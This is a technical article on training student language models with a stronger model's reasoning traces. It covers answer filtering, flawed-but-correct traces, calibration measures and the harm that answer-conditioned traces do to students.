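# Reasoning traces written by a stronger model as training data: inherited errors, bias and missing confidence

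## How a stronger model's reasoning becomes training data

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought or a rationale, is the text that a language model writes on its way to an answer. It usually restates the problem, tries an approach, carries out the calculations, sometimes abandons a line of work, and ends in a result. Since about 2022, developers have collected the traces of a strong model, the teacher, and trained another model, the student, to write similar text. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation.

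The Chinese company DeepSeek printed several of its training examples in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In one, the task is to find the positive integer n for which a certain minimum, taken over positive numbers that add up to 17, is an integer. The trace begins with a comparison to paths on a grid, switches to calculus, and derives the formula √(n⁴ + 289). It continues with "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps," then rechecks the derivation, factors 289 and arrives at n = 12. A short, clean solution for the reader follows. A student model trained on this example learns to write all of it, including the doubt and the rechecking.

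### From question to training example

The developer starts with questions, preferably ones with known answers, such as competition mathematics, programming tasks with test cases and multiple-choice science. The teacher attempts each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the attempts differ. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), three open-weight teachers (models whose parameters anyone can download) each wrote five attempts at every physics problem, and the researchers kept only the attempts that ended in the correct result.

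That last step is the final-answer filter, a form of rejection sampling. It compares each attempt's final answer with the known one and ignores the steps in between, so it requires a checkable answer. DeepSeek compared mathematical expressions with a computer algebra library and had another of its models judge answers that fixed rules could not compare. It left proofs out of its reinforcement learning questions because their correctness is hard to determine. Most developers also filter traces by form. DeepSeek, for example, threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

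The filter changes which questions the student sees. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 attempts per problem from Qwen3-32B, an open model, on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high school students. All 64 attempts failed on about 13% of the hard problems. Problems like these drop out of the training set, so it tilts towards problems the teacher already solves fairly easily.

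Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The student receives the question and the teacher's text up to some point, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow. Training then adjusts the student's parameters so that the teacher's actual next token becomes more probable. For a set D of questions x, each paired with a text z made up of the trace and the answer, training minimises the loss

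$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,z)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|z|}\log P_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the student's parameters and P_θ for the probability that the student gives to token t after reading everything before it. A token to which the student gave 90% adds about 0.11 to the sum. A token at 1% adds 4.6, so the pressure falls mostly on what the student did not expect. Zhang and colleagues write the same sum in two parts, one for the trace and one for the answer. The trace is usually much longer, so it supplies most of the terms. No term depends on whether a step is true, and a false step that got past the filter counts as much as a sound one.

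The teacher assigns a probability to every possible token at each position, but the student sees only the sampled text. If the teacher gives 55% to a token that opens an algebraic solution and 45% to one that opens a geometric solution, a sampled trace contains only one of them, and the loss treats that token as the only correct one. Sampling several traces per question recovers some of the distribution. Training on the teacher's full probabilities would recover more, but *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) gives two reasons why sampled text dominates. Proprietary models often do not expose their probabilities, and different model families split text into different tokens, so one model's probabilities do not map directly onto the other's vocabulary.

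These obstacles can disappear when a developer owns both models. The French company Mistral reports in *Ministral 3* (2026) that ordinary fine-tuning left its 3-billion-parameter model brittle and wordy, with repetitions and outputs that never ended. Training the model on the probabilities of a larger Mistral model reduced the wordiness and made later reinforcement learning more stable. In a related method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities correct it token by token. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, treat this method as the new element in this year's recipes.

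Some developers stop after fine-tuning, while others use it as a warm-up, or cold start, for reinforcement learning. In that stage the student writes its own attempts at a question and a program scores the final answers. DeepSeek, for example, sampled 16 attempts per question, then raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average and lowered the probability of the rest. Mistral used both stages to train its reasoning model Magistral Small. According to *Magistral* (2025), the company fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter student on correct traces from a larger model, Magistral Medium, together with that model's responses to a wide range of other prompts and 10% general instruction data. It then ran reinforcement learning on the student. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports the same order in the published recipes of DeepSeek-R1 and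 Alibaba's Qwen3, but adds that leading developers repeat the cycle, collecting new traces after each round of reinforcement learning.

### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Early work used one model as both writer and learner, without a stronger model. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, write rationales for a set of questions. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model as the writer. When the model got a question wrong, they put the correct answer into the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then deleted this hint from the training example, so the model appeared to have reached the answer unaided. Reasoning written with the answer in the prompt is an answer-conditioned trace. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge,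 the method reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that had learned to answer directly. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that the filter relies on the assumption that rationales with correct answers are better than those with incorrect ones.

In December 2022, two papers moved to separate models, with large teachers and smaller students: *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, by Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, and *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, by Ho, Schmid and Yun. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), by Hsieh and colleagues, small T5 models trained with rationales from a larger model outperformed Google's much larger PaLM, which was prompted with a few examples. On one test of logical inference, a student 45 times smaller than PaLM outperformed it using half of the available unlabelled questions.

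DeepSeek-R1 combined the two uses of traces in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its traces were difficult to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make warm-up data for the final model, DeepSeek sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the output. DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on this data. R1-Zero had been made from the same base model, so this stage resembled self-teaching more than distillation from a stronger model.

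R1-Zero had scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, but the model fresh from the warm-up scored 59.0%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the warm-up set. The warmed-up model was better at following instructions, scoring 71.7% on a test where R1-Zero had scored 46.6%. The next round of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score to 74.0%.

DeepSeek then built a much larger set of about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1, and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on it without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with no traces from a teacher. For models of that size, training on a stronger model's reasoning took less compute and produced better results than reinforcement learning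 alone, at least with the reinforcement learning methods of that time.

Training one model on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, is now routine. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that distillation has moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China, and notes that the method is prevalent elsewhere too. The review covers distillation from plain answers and code as well as from reasoning. In the United States, NVIDIA used reasoning traces for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), having DeepSeek-V4-Pro write four for each science problem and sixteen for the harder ones. Science reasoning made up 23.5 billion of the 40 billion tokens in the final training blend. NVIDIA used that blend, together with reinforcement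 learning, to train a specialised reasoning model that matched or outperformed DeepSeek-V4-Pro on difficult benchmarks. That model then served as a teacher itself, so one model's traits can pass through more than one generation of models.

Using an open-weight teacher is typical. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, developers turned more often to models they could run themselves after closed services stopped returning full reasoning traces.

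### Why developers prefer machine-written traces

The most obvious reason to train on a stronger model's reasoning is cost. Zelikman and colleagues considered it infeasible to have people write rationales for every interesting kind of problem. DeepSeek estimates that computing for its fine-tuning data cost $10,000, or a little more than one cent for each of the 804,745 samples, excluding annotators' pay. Developers can avoid even that expense by using public collections such as s1K and OpenThoughts, both of which *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) discusses.

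The traces are also longer than the solutions people usually write. DeepSeek's samples average 5,355 tokens, or several pages per problem, and the mathematical ones average 6,094. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, human solutions often omit the reflection and verification that a model needs to see in order to learn them.

The remaining reason is that machine text is closer to what a student model would already write, so the student starts with a lower loss and has to change less. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, trained a separate model to rewrite a teacher's traces into text that the student predicts more easily. Students trained on the rewritten traces did better than those trained on the originals, but the rewriting also removed abandoned lines of reasoning, so the gain can't be attributed to closeness alone. DeepSeek reports that students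 trained on good teacher outputs consistently beat models trained on human-written data, but this comparison doesn't separate closeness from the other advantages of teacher text.

Training on a stronger model's traces does not guarantee that a given student will improve. Kajitsuka and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which had already been trained extensively, on mathematical traces, and most of them got worse. On 15 other tasks, chosen because the teachers were far ahead of the students, distillation helped in most cases, and when two teachers differed widely in ability, the stronger one was at least as good a choice. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports the opposite on a test of learning from supplied material. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student, at 19.7, while a mid-ranked teacher produced the best,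 at 22.8. The students' traces were about as long as their teachers'.

The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. In Kajitsuka and colleagues' experiments, a stronger teacher helped mainly because it solved more questions, which left more traces after filtering. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, however, the students all trained on the same prompts. In any case, testing the student is more reliable than judging a teacher by its own score.

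### Measuring confidence

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to write down the probability that their answers were right. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on some easy ones.

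Expected calibration error captures gaps of this kind. It sorts N answers into groups by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those distances with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

where n_m is the number of answers in group m. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence p_i and the outcome o_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

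$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both expected calibration error and the Brier score. For example, a model might answer ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and get four of the first group and two of the second right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, and each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, which divided by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225.

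The same ten answers with other confidence levels show how the measures differ:

| Confidence in the first five / the other five | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| 80% / 40% | 0 | 0.200 |

A model that gives every answer 60% confidence has no calibration error here, because six of the ten answers are right. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust, and its Brier score is worse than the overconfident model's. The last row has the right level of confidence and also separates the stronger answers from the weaker ones. Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real estimate needs many more.

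These measures make it possible to distinguish three faults in a set of traces. An error occurs in a single trace, such as calculating 17 squared as 279 or drawing a conclusion that does not follow. Systematic bias appears only across many traces, when they all lean towards the same method, the same kind of answer or the same assumption about people, though each may be sound on its own. Confidence is lost when the traces do not show how reliably the teacher solves each problem. A teacher may solve one problem in all ten attempts and another in only two, but the filter keeps correct traces for both, and the text may give the student no way to tell them apart.

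## Flawed reasoning that passes the final-answer check

The final-answer filter ignores the intermediate steps, so traces with bad reasoning can pass it. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the fraction 16/64. Striking out both 6s gives 1/4, which is right, but the method fails for nearly every other fraction. A trace containing that step passes the filter. It is a flawed positive, a trace that reaches the right answer through at least one invalid or false step.

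### How large the flawed share can be

Suppose that a teacher's trace on some question is sound with probability s, and that a sound trace always ends in the right answer. An unsound trace still ends there with probability g. Out of all attempts, the filter keeps a fraction s that are sound and a fraction (1 − s)g that are right despite a flaw. The flawed share of what it keeps is therefore

$$F = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}$$

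If s = 0.6 and g = 0.25, a teacher that attempts a question 1,000 times writes 600 sound traces and 400 unsound ones, and 100 of the unsound ones reach the right answer. The filter keeps 700 traces, 14% of which are flawed. For 1,000 attempts at a harder question, with s = 0.2 and the same g, it keeps 200 sound traces and 200 unsound ones, so half of the traces it keeps are flawed.

| Probability that a trace is sound (s) | Flawed share if g = 0.05 | Flawed share if g = 0.25 |
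|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 49% | 83% |

Hard questions yield the worst data, and the answers alone give no sign of it, because every kept trace ends correctly. The developer does know the pass rate p, the fraction of attempts that end in the right answer. Since p = s + (1 − s)g, the flawed share also equals

$$F = \frac{g}{1-g}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

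so at g = 0.25 a question with a pass rate of 40% contributes as many flawed traces as sound ones.

The developer doesn't know g. A random guess succeeds a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options, and one time in a thousand on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But an unsound trace is rarely a random guess. The model may extrapolate from a few small cases, reproduce a memorized answer, or make a slip that doesn't affect the result, and all of these push g above chance. The value of g may also vary with difficulty. If it is lower on harder questions, the flawed share rises more slowly than in the table.

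The sampling scheme also affects the share of flawed traces. Suppose that half of the questions have s = 0.6, the other half have s = 0.2, and g is 0.25 for all of them. If the developer keeps every correct attempt, 27% of the resulting set is flawed. Keeping one correct trace per question, so that easy questions don't contribute more traces than hard ones, raises this to 32%.

### What annotators found behind correct answers

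In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions step by step to measure the share that were flawed. The solutions came from six open models, three from the general-purpose Llama family and three from the mathematical Qwen2.5-Math family. The models solved 100 high school competition problems from MATH, 90 problems from three years of the AIME, and 100 Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The annotators marked a solution as flawed if it skipped essential steps, contained a logical error such as an unjustified assumption, miscalculated, or misread a concept or the problem itself. They ignored minor slips that did not affect the answer.

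For the largest Qwen model, the flawed share of correct answers rose with the difficulty of the test, in line with the formula. On the AIME problems, the Llama models had a higher flawed share than the Qwen models, and even the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than the Llama model with 70 billion. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's skipped steps and logical errors. A larger teacher therefore does not necessarily write cleaner traces. None of the six models writes the long, self-checking traces that developers now distil, and the rates could differ for those. Work on FAPO, a reinforcement learning method, puts the flawed share at 20% to 40% of correct outputs.

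Mang and colleagues looked more closely at the kinds of flaw. They studied a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Four annotators examined its correct answers on four sets of competition problems, following an automated first pass, and sorted the flaws into six kinds:

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
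| Numerical coincidence | Striking out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing x = 1003 after confused work that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the best case | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

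The flaws differ in how much harm they could do as training data. A trace that neglects to check for zero usually needs only one more sentence to be a proper solution, but one that reaches the right answer through a coincidence in the numbers teaches a method that will fail on the next problem. The irrelevant errors in the table's last row are mostly of a kind that Wang's annotators chose to overlook, so the two studies' counts are not directly comparable.

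A solution can contain several flaws and still reach the correct answer. In an example from Mang and colleagues, the task is to find all pairs of functions on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation. The model tries two pairs and rejects both. It then gives the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checks this pair only for n = 1 and presents it as the only solution. It also confuses applying f twice with squaring.

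Mang and colleagues call this sudden arrival at a correct expression a "miracle step". To test whether the model could reach such answers without reasoning, they made it answer immediately, with no written steps, and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, and for 63% of those on which its reasoning had other kinds of flaw. Across the four sets of problems, the figure ranged from 33% to 73%. By comparison, 64 different random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The researchers think the model had probably seen some of the questions and answers in its original training and remembered the answers without the derivations. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and that easy problems or good rules of thumb may also contribute.

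The strongest models of 2025 made such errors too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading systems. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were selected to provoke flawed reasoning, so these figures do not estimate how often the models reason badly in general.

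Taking more samples does not solve the problem on hard questions. As Mang and colleagues let the smaller model make more attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising, but the share with at least one sound solution began to level off at around 64 attempts. After 1,024 attempts, 26.7% of problems had a sound solution, 31.2 points below the share with a correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged soundness, after the researchers had found that it agreed well with expert annotators. The result implies that a developer who keeps sampling until every hard question has a trace with a correct answer will collect only flawed traces for some questions.

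### Showing the teacher the answer

When a model failed a question, STaR, a self-teaching method from 2022, gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write a new trace. Later methods also use these answer-conditioned traces, some of them exclusively.

In the formula, the hint drives g towards 1. A model given the answer will almost always end with it, however poor its reasoning, so the flawed share approaches 1 − s and the filter removes almost nothing. The traces can then be good only if the hint makes the reasoning itself sounder. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested this on four small or mid-sized commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one test, the models looked for errors in given reasoning steps, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Eleven of the 12 comparisons, three kinds of error for each model,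 showed no significant difference. When the models wrote their own traces, automatic quality scores improved on one set of everyday reasoning questions but showed no consistent gain elsewhere.

Those scores did not show much harm from the hint either. Finding the harm requires training a student, which Lee, Lee and colleagues did in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026). They kept almost everything except the prompt the same. In the main runs, Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, both wrote the traces and trained on them (self-distillation).

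For each mathematics problem, the model wrote two traces from the question alone and two from a prompt that also included the correct answer and a request for reasoning that leads to it. The researchers kept the first correct trace of each type. They restricted the data to the 935 problems that the model solved under both prompts, and trained one student on each set with identical settings. Neither student's training prompts included the answer.

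On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, the student trained on ordinary traces scored 95.1%, practically the same as the untrained model's 95.2%. The student trained on answer-conditioned traces scored 78.9%. These figures are averages over three training runs. The gap was wider on harder tests:

| Test | Ordinary traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
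| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| University science (Minerva) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| Harder competition problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

On MATH-500, the two students did equally well on the easiest level and were about 20 points apart on the two hardest. Answer-conditioned traces are shorter, so length could have caused the gap. Lee and colleagues cut each ordinary trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, keeping the correct answer. A student trained on the shortened traces scored 95.0%.

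Self-distillation added nothing to Qwen3-8B even with ordinary traces, so the bad traces could only damage an already strong model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had more room to improve. Training on its own ordinary traces raised its score from 79.6% to 89.7%, while training on its answer-conditioned traces raised it only to 82.4%. A developer who saw only the increase to 82.4% would have concluded that the method worked.

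### What goes wrong in an answer-conditioned trace

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the answer still visible but with different instructions. When they told the model to derive the result from scratch and state the answer only at the end, the student scored 90.7%, recovering 11.8 of the 16.2 lost points. With two neutral instructions, which did not ask for reasoning towards the answer, the students scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the damage therefore came from asking the model to argue towards a known conclusion, and little came from the answer being visible. The remaining loss may be slightly larger than it appears, because the researchers trained the two neutral versions with a different memory setting, under which a single run on ordinary traces scored 96.2%.

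The instruction changes where the answer appears. Lee and colleagues measured how often a trace mentions the correct answer within its first fifth. For a set C of traces, where pos(c) is the relative position of the first mention in trace c, this answer-first rate is

$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{pos}(c)<0.2\right]$$

The rate of early answer mentions was 26.6% for ordinary traces, 36.0% for "derive first" traces and 47.4% for answer-conditioned traces. Some problems have answers that come up early in any solution, so an early mention doesn't prove that the reasoning ran backwards from the answer.

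The damage makes sense given how fine-tuning works. The student doesn't know the answer to a new question, so it has to draw its trace from P(z | x), the distribution of traces z given only the question x. The answer-conditioned traces come from P(z | x, a), where a is the correct answer. If their opening lines depend on a, training makes the student more likely to write lines it has no basis for. It can learn to assert an answer early, but the traces don't show it how to know which answer to assert.

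The students' behaviour fits this account. On test problems with no answer in the prompt, the student trained on answer-conditioned traces stated its own final answer early 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other student. The gap was still 9.4 points on problems that both students and the original model had solved. Much of the gap disappears when position is measured in characters from the start rather than relative to the solution's length, because the answer-conditioned student also writes longer solutions. Its test solutions averaged about 17,900 characters, compared with 13,900 for the other student, even though it was trained on shorter traces. It ran out of space before reaching an answer on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. Even on problems that both finished, it was 9.5 points less accurate.

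To find out which traces did the harm, Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. A fair comparison has to account for differences between the problems in the two groups. In fact, even the ordinary traces for the first group's problems mentioned the answer early 48.9% of the time, against 6.0% for the second group's. So the researchers also trained two students on ordinary traces for the same problems:

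| Problems | Ordinary traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stated early (438) | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| Answer stated later or never (497) | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

The difference between the two gaps is 21.2 points in the scores above, which come from one training run. The headline result of 16.9 points uses an average over three runs. In those runs, the students trained on late-answer traces beat those trained on early-answer traces by 22.0, 13.2 and 18.0 points, or 17.7 on average. Subtracting the 0.8-point difference between the two students trained on ordinary traces leaves 16.9.

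When the line that first stated the answer was deleted from each early-answer trace, the student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, although the cut typically removed only 1.4% of the text. Most of the remaining text seems to have been usable training material, which complicates the idea that the whole trace is a rationalisation. The result also shows that data can be harmful without containing false steps. The deleted line states the correct answer, so a checker that marked each step as true or false would not flag it.

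Lee and colleagues found no harm on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the student trained on answer-conditioned traces scored 40.2% and the other student 37.6%. On a sample of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 54.0% and 54.8%. Neither difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The researchers attribute this to how little derivation is needed to choose an option. But both students had trained on mathematics. The experiment did not test training on answer-conditioned traces for multiple-choice questions, the kind of training that produced STaR's best-known result, on CommonsenseQA.

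The harm extended to programming. A student trained on traces that Qwen3-8B wrote with a reference solution in its prompt passed 58.8% of the problems in MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, compared with 68.3% for a student trained on ordinary traces. Every program in both training sets had passed its tests.

### When another model is the teacher

The main experiment has one model learning from itself, whereas most distillation uses two. Lee and colleagues ran three tests with separate teachers, all scored on MATH-500:

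| Teacher | Student | Ordinary traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-8B | 94.0 | 79.2 | 14.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Qwen3-8B | 93.0 | 82.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.7 | 78.9 | 6.9 |

The first two teachers come from different model families than their student, so the damage is not limited to models trained on text in their own style. But neither teacher is clearly stronger than the student, since all three models score between 94% and 96% on the test before any training. Only the last row has a larger model teaching a smaller one, and its result is the least certain. The gap was 16.8 points in one run, 4.0 in another and slightly negative in the third. Even with ordinary traces, this student fell below the 92.6% it had scored before training. The evidence that answer-conditioned traces do harm is strong, but the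 size of that harm is still poorly known in the usual case, where a strong teacher trains a weak student.

The extent of the damage also varies by model. In self-distillation runs on eight reasoning models, the gap on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. The gap had a correlation of 0.96 with how much the answer-first rate rose when the answer was in the prompt. Lee and colleagues used this relation to predict a gap of 17.4 points for the Nemotron model before training, and observed 17.6. A developer could screen a teacher by comparing a small sample of traces it writes with and without the answer in the prompt. But eight is a small number of models, and the researchers excluded a ninth, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students broke down and hardly ever finished an answer.

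The main experiment shows the answer for every problem, but a developer need not do so. Lee and colleagues also reproduced STaR's arrangement, which adds hinted traces to a set of ordinary ones only for problems where ordinary attempts failed. With Qwen3-8B, the hinted traces made up 45.8% of the data and lowered the score from 95.2% to 91.2%. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they made up 27.6% and lowered the score by 1.5 points. These losses are much smaller than in the main experiment, perhaps because the extra problems also taught the student something new, but they occurred even though all the added data had passed the filter.

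### Why filtering by correctness can fail to help

Even a filter that lets some flawed traces through should improve the data, because it removes every trace with a wrong answer. In the earlier example with s = 0.6 and g = 0.25, it lowers the flawed share from 40% to 14%. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), an open project that ran more than 1,000 experiments on training data for reasoning, tested whether such filtering improves the student.

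They varied one part of the recipe at a time, produced 31,600 examples per recipe, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. The teacher was usually DeepSeek-R1, a separate and much stronger model. To test filters, they generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and drew 31,600 examples from what was left. The fair baseline is a random half of the answers. The scores below average eight tests of mathematics, programming and science, for students trained on questions from one field at a time:

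| Selection of answers | Mathematics questions | Programming questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Agreement with the majority | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| All 63,200 answers | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |

The standard errors are about half a point, so several of these differences could be noise. Filtering for correctness seems to have helped a little with programming and hurt a little with mathematics and science. Training on the unfiltered data did at least as well as either correctness filter in each field, though it used twice as many examples. Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe.

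Unlike the final-answer filter described earlier, these filters had no known answers to compare against. For the majority filter, GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, read 16 answers to a question and picked out those that agreed. For the other filter, it judged whether an answer was correct. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker at mathematics than DeepSeek-R1, so it probably rejected many good traces and accepted bad ones.

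Other experiments in the project used more objective checks, with mixed results. In one, GPT-4o-mini wrote tests for Python programs, and a student trained on 16,000 examples filtered with those tests did slightly worse on all three programming benchmarks than one trained on 16,000 random examples. An earlier release, OpenThoughts-114K, had used answer matching and program tests throughout. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 41.9 when trained on the verified data and 45.0 on the unverified version, while a 32-billion-parameter student averaged 64.5 on the verified data and 62.1 on the unverified version. The case against filtering may therefore apply mainly to small students.

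The choice of teacher mattered more than any filter for correctness. On mathematics questions, replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, raised the student's average from 41.6 to 44.2, while using Phi-4-reasoning-plus lowered it to 30.6. QwQ-32B was also the best teacher for programming questions, with 44.2, but the size of its lead is unclear because Guha and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1's result as 42.3 in one table and 38.0 in another. DeepSeek-R1 itself scores higher than QwQ-32B on several of the tests, by 8 to 23 points in programming and science, so a higher rate of correct answers does not by itself explain why QwQ-32B's traces were more useful.

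One way to reconcile these results with the evidence that flawed traces are common is that a trace with a wrong final answer can still be useful. It may contain thousands of tokens of sound work before one mistake, and the filter discards all of it. In another OpenThoughts experiment, removing self-checking phrases such as "wait" and the text around them cut the average trace from 11,600 tokens to about 300 and nearly halved the student's scores. This removed most of the reasoning along with the rechecking, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it suggests that students benefit from long worked explorations, which traces with wrong answers can also provide.

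Filtering also reduces the share of hard questions. With g at 0.25, if half of the attempts are at questions with s = 0.6 and half at questions with s = 0.2, the harder questions fall from 50% of the data to 36% after filtering. The OpenThoughts results suggest that this hurts performance. For mathematics, choosing questions that drew long responses from another model, a rough sign of difficulty, raised the average score from 35.2 to 41.9 compared with choosing at random. For programming, choosing questions that a model had rated as difficult raised it from 39.7 to 43.0. Removing hard questions could therefore lower performance as much as cleaner answers raise it.

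The flawed positives stay in the data. They are most common on the hard questions. In the example above, half of the traces kept for those questions would be flawed even if the filter compared every answer perfectly with the known one. None of the OpenThoughts filters systematically checked the intermediate steps, so the experiments do not show the effect of also removing flawed positives. The benchmarks miss these flaws too, because they score only final answers and working programs. If a student model had learned to test three cases and assert a general rule, its answer would still be marked correct whenever the rule happened to be true.

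## What a student learns from wrong traces, and what reinforcement learning changes

The simplest expectation is that copied mistakes compound. If each step of a chain is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps, a chain of n steps is free of error with probability

$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

At 2% error per step, 82% of 10-step chains have no errors, but only 36% of 50-step chains and 13% of 100-step chains do. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) discusses the same argument for single tokens, where a 1% error rate leaves only 37% of 100-token texts without a mistake. Reasoning models routinely solve hard problems with traces of several thousand tokens, although by this argument such traces would almost never succeed.

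The formula treats errors as equally likely at every step, independent of one another and impossible to repair. Using it to predict wrong answers also means assuming that every error makes the final answer wrong. But errors tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how often models lost track of a changing state, and found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Some of this difference may be because errors become more common later in a trace. Clustering barely changes the calculation, however. At those two rates, about 21% of 50-step chains would contain no errors, compared with 19% if the same number of errors fell at random.

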